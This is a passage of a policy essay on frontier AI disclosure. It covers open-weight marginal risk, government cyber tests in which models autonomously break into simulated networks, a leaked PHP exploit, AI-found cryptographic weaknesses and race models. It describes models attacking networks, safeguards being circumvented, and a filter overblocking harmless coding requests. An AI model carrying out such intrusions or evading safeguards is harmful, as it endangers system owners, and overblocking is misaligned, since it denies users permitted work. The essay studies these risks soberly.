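Negotiation is the only one of the three remedies that could give a country early warning about the most capable closed models, and it costs the least. But a company can't guarantee access that its own government may forbid. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July the Trump administration was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A foreign government with a signed agreement from either company therefore still needed Washington's consent.

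A company can promise to go to court if any government orders it to suspend service, as Microsoft has promised its cloud customers in Europe. Such a promise has some value, but a lawsuit keeps a service running only if a judge quickly blocks the order, and Anthropic chose to negotiate when it was in that position.

Customer countries can also try to make themselves harder to cut off. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the Australian prime minister's department, recommends encouraging AI companies to set up research and safety work in Australia to "maximise leverage" over them. Britain's leverage is AISI's expertise, which may have helped to restore access in October, although the reasons for the reversal are not public. This kind of influence would make both countries somewhat less independent, because a government that wants a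 company to open an office will be slower to fine it.

A firmer guarantee would have to come from the supplier's government. At the G7 summit in June, leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced systems. Chatham House expects such a scheme to increase fears of a cybersecurity gap between participating countries and all others. Countries left out would have good reason to turn to Chinese open models, and RUSI notes that Huawei is already marketing DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America.

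## Does disclosure make misuse easier?

The countries asking for access to frontier models and the officials who would limit it are both guessing how much easier an attack becomes when more people have a model or know about it. That depends first on what the developer discloses.

Publishing a model's weights permanently gives others all of the model's capabilities, including ones nobody thought to test. Announcing that a capability exists, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April, doesn't give anyone a tool, but it tells other laboratories that the work is possible and warns defenders to hurry. Publishing a dangerous finding, such as a flaw in a widely used program, gives attackers one specific opening until everyone has installed the fix. People often use evidence about one of these kinds of disclosure to argue about another, but most of it doesn't apply.

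### The marginal-risk method

OpenAI reasoned informally about marginal risk when it released the full GPT-2. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) turned the idea into a six-step procedure based on threat modelling in computer security. The analyst applies the procedure to one kind of misuse at a time. One of the paper's examples is the use of AI to find software flaws automatically.

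1. Identify the threat, including who would attack and with what resources. For flaw-finding, the attackers range from lone hackers to states.
2. Establish how much risk exists without open models. Hackers already had free tools for finding flaws, and they need only one flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them.
3. Describe the existing defences. Companies layer their protections, search their own code with the same tools and pay outsiders to report flaws.
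4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which attackers had successfully used an open model to automate flaw-finding.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt. Language models can help them too, for example by extending automated tests to more of a program's code.
6. State the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that more capable models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

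Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk of open models for finding software flaws was low. Using the same method, they reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images made without consent, because users could retrain open image models to depict a particular person and run them on a phone, and there were already many real victims. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies could still be right, but none showed on its own that open models increased the danger.

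The result depends heavily on what the model is compared with in step 4, because a model can add a great deal to what a search engine offers but almost nothing to what another open model offers. Kapoor and colleagues also warn against assuming that a closed model is safe, because people get around its safeguards and the provider often can't tell whether someone looking for flaws is a defender or an attacker.

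The 2024 conclusion about flaw-finding is no longer a good guide, because the backlog of unpatched flaws in Project Glasswing cast doubt on the assumptions in step 6. The method is still useful because it shows which assumption to re-examine.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their marginal risk framework doesn't weigh the benefits of a release against the risks and can't assess dangers nobody has thought of. The GPT-2 ratings showed another problem, which is that small increases add up. If each of five releases lets 10 per cent more people carry out some attack, each increase looks minor, but together they raise the number by 61 per cent (1.1^5 = 1.61).

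### When published knowledge helps attackers more

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. Attackers gain little from a publication if they would have acquired the knowledge anyway or can't use it. For example, an intelligence service may already know about an exploit described in a new paper, and a petty thief may not understand it. The people who gain most are therefore in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it.

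The same two questions apply to defenders, but it also matters whether the publication will lead more people to work on a defence, whether an effective defence exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

Software flaws are good candidates for disclosure. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw completely. Many computers install it automatically. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret gives less protection. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a weakness in master-key systems that a researcher published in 2003, which could be fully fixed only by replacing the systems. Some biological viruses are even harder to defend against, because nobody has managed to make a vaccine for them.

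AI researchers borrowed their arguments for openness from software security. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and published its code, reasoning that attackers could easily build their own and that defenders needed to study the threat. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile. Their success is also some of the best evidence that announcing a model can help others reproduce it, since OpenAI had already described GPT-2 and published a small version.

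Shevlane and Dafoe thought that openness probably brings smaller security benefits in AI than in software. Software flaws can be patched, for instance, but there is no comparable fix for people's susceptibility to fake news. The difference has become less clear since 2020, because the models that now worry governments most are good at attacking software. Programmers can patch each flaw such a model finds, but the model can still be used to find others. Shevlane and Dafoe's argument for disclosure in software therefore supports publishing individual flaws, at least once a fix is ready, but gives little support to publishing the weights of a model that finds them.

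Shevlane and Dafoe also argue that a developer should ask what decision it would want the whole field to make. They reject the excuse, which the marginal-risk method can seem to offer, that a model adds little risk because someone else will soon publish something similar. This dispute is partly about responsibility, so no experiment can settle it, and it affects how to read the most careful test that a developer has published.

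### Retraining an open model to do harm

Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to make the larger one as dangerous as possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how the researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at a task. They trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and on cybersecurity contests in which players break into practice systems. They then compared the result with closed and open models on tests of dangerous capabilities.

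OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes tests of whether an attacker could retrain the model to reach "High" capability, the level below "Critical" in OpenAI's safety framework. The retrained model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below High. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. On most tests another open model already scored about as well, although gpt-oss may have added slightly to what was available.

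The answer to the first question was good evidence at the time, because few attackers could train a model as well as OpenAI could. But released weights can't be withdrawn and training methods improve, so somebody might be able to make the same model more capable in 2027. The second answer relies on the comparison that Shevlane and Dafoe distrust, and it leaves out how small increments add up.

By 2026 there were much stronger open models to test. The security firm Irregular ran its own copy of Moonshot's Kimi K3, as an attacker might. Its report, *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, describes strong results on short technical tasks, where the model was particularly effective at turning partial access into a complete attack. Neither Irregular nor the government testers of Kimi K3 first retrained the model for harm, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, so their results give a lower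 limit on what a determined attacker could achieve. The gpt-oss experiment was better designed, but the model it tested is now far from the frontier.

Running Kimi K3 takes a lot of hardware. Even if a user compresses each of its 2.8 trillion parameters to half a byte, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about 18 Nvidia H100 chips. At $2 an hour per chip, that costs $36 an hour. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, this expense limits casual users' capacity to apply what they download, but it wouldn't stop an organised criminal group.

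### The government tests of Kimi K3

AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together and published the results on 23 July 2026, four days before its weights were due for release (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). One of the two main tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser and measures how far the model gets towards a working exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which was the most cyber-capable open model in June. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable closed models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

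The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a small corporate network. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Kimi K3 step 17 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from 0.3 to 45 per cent, so the average number of steps is a better measure of the difference between the models.

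People on both sides of the debate can cite these results. Kimi K3 was well behind the best closed models, but it was a clear advance over GLM-5.2 in what anyone could download. Its lead over GLM-5.2 is the closer measure of the marginal risk of publishing it.

Neither comparison matches the choice an attacker had. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. An attacker in July could therefore choose between a weaker model that cooperated and stronger ones that often refused. The weaker model might well have been more useful, but the tests didn't measure this.

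How much disclosure matters depends on how well closed models' safeguards work. OpenAI reports that, in its tests, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of attempts to get forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals alone would not stop a patient attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. But OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky, so an attacker may not get ten attempts.

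AISI and CAISI called their assessment preliminary. The simulated network had a deliberate entry point and no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The result shows that Kimi K3 could sometimes take over a small, badly protected network once it had initial access, but the test didn't measure how it would do against a bank's network.

### What GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra can do

In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones". By July, an open model had completed it once. AISI has since built harder networks, and in December it reported that two closed models had completed the hardest, Zero Energy.

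AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger protections and no planted way in. The models started with a connection to the network but no account on it, and had to gain control of the company's research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

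*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models did original security research without being given a plan, testing hypotheses and building their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. At these prices, money would hardly limit an attacker who had either model without its safeguards.

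Several features of the test made it easier for the models to succeed. The network's computers had automatic protection, but no person or AI responded to intrusions. AISI had turned off one important Windows protection for technical reasons, and the software lacked recent patches. A setup error also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking through the outer ones. But a bigger budget or a human guiding the model might have produced better results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which a marginal-risk analysis would need.

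A second assessment, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but had not successfully attacked fully hardened targets. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on short tasks in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its score for evading detection was 52 per cent, compared with Sol's 51 per cent. AISI's test could not reveal this weakness in evading detection because Zero Energy had nobody watching for intruders. An organisation that monitors its network closely may therefore be considerably safer than one would infer from the 12 successes out of 12.

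AISI says its result supports OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can independently find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

Both models are closed, and AISI had disabled their cyber safeguards, so its results show roughly what abilities people would get if someone published or stole the weights. If open models keep trailing closed ones in cyber tasks by four to seven months, an open model with similar abilities could appear by mid-2027.

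### The PHP flaws of October 2026

A case from October shows what can happen when a dangerous finding gets out early. PHP is a programming language used by about 70 per cent of websites. On 21 October 2026, its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker take over a server without logging in. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that OpenAI said frontier AI had found the problem before attackers did.

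Tredger (2026) recounts in *PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call* that researchers noticed a possible weakness in 2024 but could not work out how anyone would exploit it. AI later supplied the missing step. Details then reportedly leaked before the planned announcement, and Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October, four days before the fixes. Even if defenders found the flaws first, they lost their head start before any ordinary website could benefit from it.

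Website operators hurried to install the fixes, and some took their sites offline in the meantime. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to theirs, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026). *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that these measures were precautions and don't show that anyone had hacked the sites. AI also helped defenders test the fixes.

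Accounts seem to differ on how widely attackers then exploited the flaws. Arghire reports "mass activity" soon after the fixes came out, and Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* (2026) describes the flaws as actively weaponised. But SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026) found that by 26 October attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, and no mass exploitation had been reported. Much of the activity may have been scans and failed attempts, which would make all three accounts compatible.

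The case only partly fits Shevlane and Dafoe's favourable picture of software. A complete fix existed, but it had to reach the operators of a huge number of servers, many running outdated versions of PHP. Cross (2026) notes in *PHP Patches Fix Critical PHP2Shell RCE Vulnerabilities* that updating WordPress, the popular website software that runs on PHP, did not remove the flaws. The researchers at the security company Wiz who helped disclose the flaws said that frontier models had made it much easier to turn the old bug into a working exploit.

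Those models also make hints more dangerous. In 2024, someone who heard that PHP might have a theoretical weakness could do little with it, but in 2026 an attacker with a good enough model might need only the hint. Researchers therefore have a reason to tell maintainers quickly and say very little to anyone else until the fix is ready.

The leak may have caused harm that went undetected, since five days is a short time in which to discover break-ins and competent intruders try not to be noticed. The shutdowns and rapid patching presumably prevented damage, but they also burdened the sites and their users. The case also provides little evidence about open weights, because the researchers who worked out the attack used OpenAI's closed models.

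### Results that would change people's minds

The most useful missing experiment would compare several groups of people with moderate hacking skills as they attacked the same practice network, with defenders watching it. One group would have ordinary tools and the public, safeguarded versions of closed models. A second would also have an open model, and a third would have a copy of that model that experts had retrained for attack.

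If the groups with open models did much better, supporters of open weights would have to accept that publishing weights adds a danger that closed release does not. If those groups did no better, Amodei and other critics would have much less reason to worry about open models in cybersecurity. The researchers would need to repeat the experiment with each new generation of models.

Real-world experience could also change people's minds. Z.ai's September model, which reportedly builds exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, is already available to anyone. If it circulates for a year without a noticeable rise in successful attacks, critics should lower their estimates of the risk. Supporters should raise theirs if investigators trace a series of serious attacks to open models.

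But such tracing is biased in favour of open models. A company that runs a closed model keeps records of what its customers ask and can report misuse when it finds it, while an attacker who runs an open model on private computers leaves no such record. Counts of known incidents will therefore tend to overstate the share of misuse that involves closed models.

The question is harder to settle for biology because nobody can ethically test whether a model helps people make a weapon. Researchers can measure whether it helps with harmless laboratory tasks, but they have to judge whether that skill would carry over. If an open model still lacked dangerous biological knowledge after experts retrained it, that would address much of the critics' concern. Evidence that a retrained open model helped novices complete difficult laboratory work, when safeguarded closed models did not, would be a strong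 reason to withhold the weights.

The effect of disclosing an individual software flaw depends largely on whether attackers can produce a working exploit before most servers have the fix. If they regularly can, even a well-coordinated announcement favours them, and maintainers should delay the technical details and automate updates where they can. A flaw that stays secret until its patch is ready would be a fairer test than the PHP case, in which the leak put attackers four days ahead of the fix.

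## Does secrecy preserve a lead, and does it make a race safer?

A leak gave attackers a four-day head start on the PHP flaws. Even a secret that nobody leaks may not last long, because rivals can copy it, steal it or work it out. If it does last, a company can use its lead to take more care or simply to stay ahead.

### How far behind the followers are

To measure a lag, an analyst picks a level of performance on a test and counts the months from when the first leading model reaches it to when the first follower does. The result depends heavily on the choice of test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, and AISI have used several.

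| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, November 2024 | Training compute of the largest open and closed models | About 15 months |
| Epoch AI, November 2024 | Open and closed models on separate benchmarks | 5 to 22 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open and closed models on an index of many benchmarks | About 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, January 2026 | Chinese and American models on the same index | About 7 months on average |
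| AISI, 2026 | Open and closed models on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |

The 2024 estimates are out of date, but they show why training compute is a poor measure of how far one model's abilities lag behind another's. DeepSeek trained R1 with little compute, so R1 would have looked much further behind OpenAI's o1 by training compute than it did by benchmark scores.

Epoch's averages for open and Chinese models probably differ because the open group includes Meta's Llama models, which Chinese laboratories were still building on in 2023. Both are averages over a period of years, so neither measures the current gap. Developers can also train for well-known public benchmarks, which probably makes lags on them look shorter. AISI's simulated networks are harder to prepare for.

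Even on a single test, the lag between closed and open models depends on what counts as success. Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's "The Last Ones" in April and Kimi K3 did so in July, which suggests a lag of three months. But Kimi K3 succeeded much less often than the best closed models. The lag for reliable attacks can't be measured until an open model matches the closed models' success rate.

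All these estimates measure the lag from the date a model became public. If leading companies' undisclosed models are about two months ahead of their public ones, a lag of four to seven months becomes six to nine, unless the followers are holding models back too.

### Copying and theft

Distillation is the easiest way for a follower to catch up, since it needs only an account. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If the average answer had 1,000 tokens, the companies would have collected 16 billion tokens, or about a thousandth of what DeepSeek's V3 trained on. Those tokens were probably far more useful than ordinary web text, because they showed a strong model reasoning and using tools. But the companies could use them only to refine models they had already trained at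 their own expense.

Distillation therefore helps explain why the followers stay so close, but not why they have capable models at all. American laboratories have since become better at blocking it, so if distillation mattered a lot, the gap should widen in 2027. But Washington's new licences for overseas computing power should widen it too, so a wider gap would not by itself show how much distillation mattered.

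A company can stop distillation completely only by withholding its model from customers and giving up the income, so it can lose its commercial lead while preserving its technical one. After the government's interventions in June, RANE, a risk intelligence firm, warned that limits on release could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell competing models abroad.

A company can lose secrets to theft even if it sells nothing. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages of trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers to benefit China. Model weights are harder to steal than research ideas, which an employee can send in an email or remember after changing jobs. At two bytes per parameter, a model the size of Muse Spark Open takes up 1.6 terabytes, and a company has some chance of noticing a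 transfer that large.

Rivals may also find the same thing independently. Cryptography has some of the best-documented cases, because governments later admitted what they had known. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British signals agency GCHQ, devised the method now called RSA in 1973, and three researchers at MIT found and published it in 1977. IBM knew of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, by 1974 and kept it secret at the NSA's request. Academics published it around 1990. The leads lasted about four and sixteen years. In 2026, two AI companies found similar secrets within months of each other.

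### The encryption findings of 2026

Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key. Most of the internet uses RSA, which relies on the difficulty of finding a huge number's prime factors, or elliptic-curve cryptography, which relies on a different hard problem. A large quantum computer could solve both problems, though nobody has built one. The US standards agency, NIST, has therefore approved "post-quantum" replacements. The best known rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

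In July Anthropic published two attacks that its researchers had discovered with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and the other worked against a reduced version of the common cipher AES (Anthropic, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them put nobody at risk. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green as saying that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at this work, because the world is replacing its algorithms anyway and can still drop the weak ones.

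Other findings stayed private. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration and the leading laboratories had been discussing them since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal it.

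The New York Times reported the request on 3 December, some weeks after the NSA made it. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the NSA wanted the two companies to stop their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. VandeHei could not establish whether every laboratory complied.

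By then a separate finding had confused the public. In November Anthropic privately showed several cryptographers some results on lattices. *How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026) describes how a speculative article in Nature and a cryptic social media post started rumours of a catastrophic breakthrough. The post pointed to the new website of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which respected cryptographers had set up to assess such news calmly, and many people took the group's existence as proof of a disaster. When Anthropic published the results on 30 November, the group found no practical break of any standard in use. The proposed attack would need more computation than known attacks.

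Two days later the NSA told the operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography faster. It said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but didn't name the systems. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects the reactions. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. British officials confirmed that there was an undisclosed discovery but saw no immediate threat.

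US agencies also said that day that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". But *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the mixture of urgency and reassurance left even security experts unsure how serious the problem was. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) blames the lack of detail for increasingly dire speculation online, including fears that banks would be vulnerable within days.

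OpenAI and Anthropic tried to end the confusion with a joint statement on 5 December. In the version posted by Anthropic (2026), they said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some current cryptography while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice results. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

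On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports of a pause and said it wasn't slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). Its statement doesn't necessarily contradict those reports, since an agency could ask two companies to stop one kind of mathematical research, without the power to compel them, and still believe it wasn't slowing AI in general. But VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally delays them, a practice VandeHei compares to a "secret regulatory regime".

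### What the secrecy achieved

The companies and the government seem to have succeeded in keeping the details private for months. They could not hide that the weaknesses existed, because they had to tell the people who run vulnerable systems to replace those systems. A foreign intelligence agency now knows that an attack exists, and can guess from Prince's advice where to look. The companies also withheld the discovery dates, presumably to keep rivals from working out how capable a model they would need to find the weaknesses.

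A rule of thumb from the cryptographer Michele Mosca shows what a delay is worth. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the years it takes to replace the encryption, and z the years until an attacker can break it. The data are in danger if

x + y > z.

Suppose a hospital's records must stay private for ten years and the hospital needs three years to replace its encryption. An attack that arrives in eight years will expose some of those records, because intruders can record encrypted traffic now and read it later. The NSA warned in its advisory that adversaries are already collecting such data. If secrecy delays the attack by one year, the hospital still has only nine of the thirteen years it needs, and replacing the encryption immediately would close at most three years of that four-year gap. For data that lose their value quickly, such as a one-day password, an extra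 year could be enough.

How long the delay lasts depends on how many others are looking. If four rivals each have a 5 per cent chance of finding a weakness in any month, the chance that none of them has found it after six months is 0.95^24, or about 29 per cent. The true odds are unknown, but two laboratories made similar discoveries within months of each other, which suggests that the odds aren't tiny. This is weaker evidence about a Chinese laboratory, because the two laboratories, OpenAI and Anthropic, have similar computing power, hire from the same small pool of researchers and may hear about each other's work.

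*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that the government should not slow research into breaking ciphers at all, but supports careful disclosure when defenders need time to respond. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, points out that people trust a cipher because many experts have tried and failed to break it. If American researchers stop trying, they learn less about which ciphers are weak, while their adversaries continue. She also doubts that anyone can contain a mathematical discovery within one country or a few laboratories.

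Goldwasser has an interest here, since she co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells products for computing on encrypted data. Her argument against a long pause is still convincing. It is weaker against a short one, because a secret that rivals will find in a year can still protect people who need six months to replace their systems. She also assumes that research by American laboratories reaches defenders before it reaches thieves, while the intelligence officials feared that it wouldn't.

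The companies accept that the government should have some role. Euronews' *Should governments, not AI firms, decide how to handle AI risks?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thinks the US government should decide how AI companies handle flaws in cryptography. But in their joint statement, OpenAI and Anthropic cited Goldwasser's argument and pointed out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research.

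### Bostrom on what a lead is for

So far a lead has meant an advantage over an attacker or a competitor. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers how a lead affects safety. He expects openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term, because any number of people can use an idea at once and it spreads faster when its owner publishes it. But he worries about the period just before someone builds very advanced AI.

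A developer with a year's lead can spend six months making its system safe and still finish first, but one with a month's lead would lose the race by doing so. Openness about source code and scientific results helps others catch up, so it can produce a race so close that any developer using a safety method that causes delay or makes its system less capable would fall behind. Bostrom thinks openness about capabilities might have the same effect. He sees much less danger in openness about safety methods and about developers' goals, since rivals who adopt better safety methods reduce the risk for everyone.

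Bostrom's conclusions also depend on whose interests count. People alive today may want AI to arrive sooner, because it might cure diseases they would otherwise die of. Someone who gives equal weight to all future generations would accept a long delay for a small reduction in the risk of permanent disaster.

By this reasoning, a lead of four to seven months over open models is long enough for the kind of delay governments asked for in 2026, such as a 30-day review. But a developer's lead over its nearest rival matters most. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is evidently much shorter than its lead over Moonshot, so keeping secrets from China would not give Anthropic much more time to be careful.

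### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016) turned part of this concern into a mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice*. It asks what happens when competing teams know more about each other. Each team i has two numbers:

- c_i is its capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ.
- s_i is the care it chooses to take, between 0 and 1. If the team wins, s_i is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

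Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest c_i − s_i wins the race. Each team values a disaster at 0, its own safe victory at 1, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

When two teams know both capabilities, the one that is behind can still win by being careless enough. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability, and s the leader's level of care. To overtake, the follower must reduce its own care to just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff is then about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win. The leader can therefore be careful only up to the point where these are equal:

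s − Δ = (1 − e)s, so s = Δ/e.

The leader can take full care (s = 1) if its lead, Δ, is greater than e. A smaller lead forces it to be more reckless. This is the most favourable equilibrium, because the leader takes even less care in the others.

If each team knows only its own capability, its equilibrium level of care is c/(1 + e). If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose μ/(2e). The level of care is capped at 1 in both cases.

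Take μ = 1 and e = 0.5. In a close race the capabilities might be 0.6 and 0.5. With full information, the leader chooses s = 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If the leader knew only its own capability, it would choose s = 0.6/1.5 = 0.4, and the chance would fall to 60 per cent.

| Chance of disaster | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Both capabilities are public |
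|---|---|---|---|
| Close race (0.6 against 0.5) | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| One-sided race (0.9 against 0.2) | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Average over all possible races | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman conclude that danger increases as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. Complete ignorance is also safest in the table, because a team that doesn't know where it stands has less reason to take risks. But companies in 2026 constantly test their own models, so only the last two columns are realistic. With these numbers, publishing both teams' capabilities makes a race more dangerous if the lead is less than one third of the leader's capability, and safer if the lead is larger. On average, it makes races safer.

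That average doesn't hold generally either. With more enmity and a wider range of capabilities (e = 1 and μ = 2), the order reverses, with 33 per cent when each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent when both are public. More competitors also make the race more dangerous. Five ignorant teams with μ = 1 and e = 0.5 would each choose s = 0.4, whereas two such teams would take full care.

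### When a small lead doesn't decide the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest c − s always wins, however small its lead. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager relax this assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024). In their model, better performance raises a team's chance of winning by an amount they can vary. They call a race decisive if a small lead greatly increases the chance of victory, and find that decisive races are usually more dangerous.

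A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose two equal teams each have a 50 per cent chance of winning, and a team that reduces its care by 0.01 gains k percentage points. If the teams value the outcomes as before, their equilibrium level of care is

s = 1/(2ke).

With e = 0.5 this is 1/k, so the teams take full care when k = 1 and a quarter of that when k = 4. Under the all-or-nothing rule, two teams that knew they were equal would take no care, since Δ = 0.

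Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also find that revealing capabilities has two opposite effects. Teams become less careful when they discover they are close, but can be more careful when they discover they are far apart. Either effect can be larger, so the model doesn't support a general policy of either secrecy or openness about capabilities.

### Whether the assumptions fit 2026

The AI race has not been very decisive so far. Several companies sell comparable models at the same time, and followers catch up within months, so the later model describes 2026 better than the earlier one. The race could become more decisive if AI systems take over most AI research, because the first laboratory to automate its research might keep extending its lead.

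Both models assume that taking more care slows a developer down, and sometimes it does. Anthropic's new filter for Fable blocked more harmless coding requests, and OpenAI's broad launch of GPT-5.6 came 12 days after its limited preview. But carelessness can also make a company lose the race. A serious incident could lead customers to leave or a government to switch off the company's AI model. A developer that expects this has a selfish reason to be careful, which neither model includes.

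The models also treat capability as separate from information about it. In practice, an announcement can help a rival build the same thing, as Brown University students did with GPT-2, so disclosure can narrow the gap between teams as well as reveal its size. Disclosing a test score would therefore be safer than disclosing a training method.

Ignorance is also less calming in reality than in the models, because the models assume that teams lacking information still know the true range of possible capabilities. In the late 1950s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. In September 1961, a US intelligence estimate that drew on satellite photographs put the number of launchers at 10 to 25. By then the United States had greatly expanded its own missile programme. An American government that overestimated China's secret AI projects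 could overreact in the same way, and better information would help prevent that.

The leading American companies are probably close enough that telling each other exactly how capable their unreleased models are would increase the pressure on them. The gap between the United States and China is larger, so the same information might be reassuring, or it might alarm US officials if the gap turned out to be smaller than they thought.

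Neither model lets the teams make an agreement. According to Euronews, Amodei would support a global pause in AI development, but only if China took part. Each government would then need to know enough about the other's laboratories to notice if they had secretly continued development, and a policy of hiding capabilities would make that much harder.

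## Are disclosures to governments and the public accurate and complete?

A pause in AI development would work only if each side could trust the other's disclosures about its laboratories. The arguments for early government access and for public disclosure laws also depend on companies disclosing what they promise to. Outsiders can seldom check disclosures directly, because they would need access to the model or the company's internal logs. But they can compare a company's promises with what it later published, and its public statements with what it told investigators.

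### What twelve companies promised

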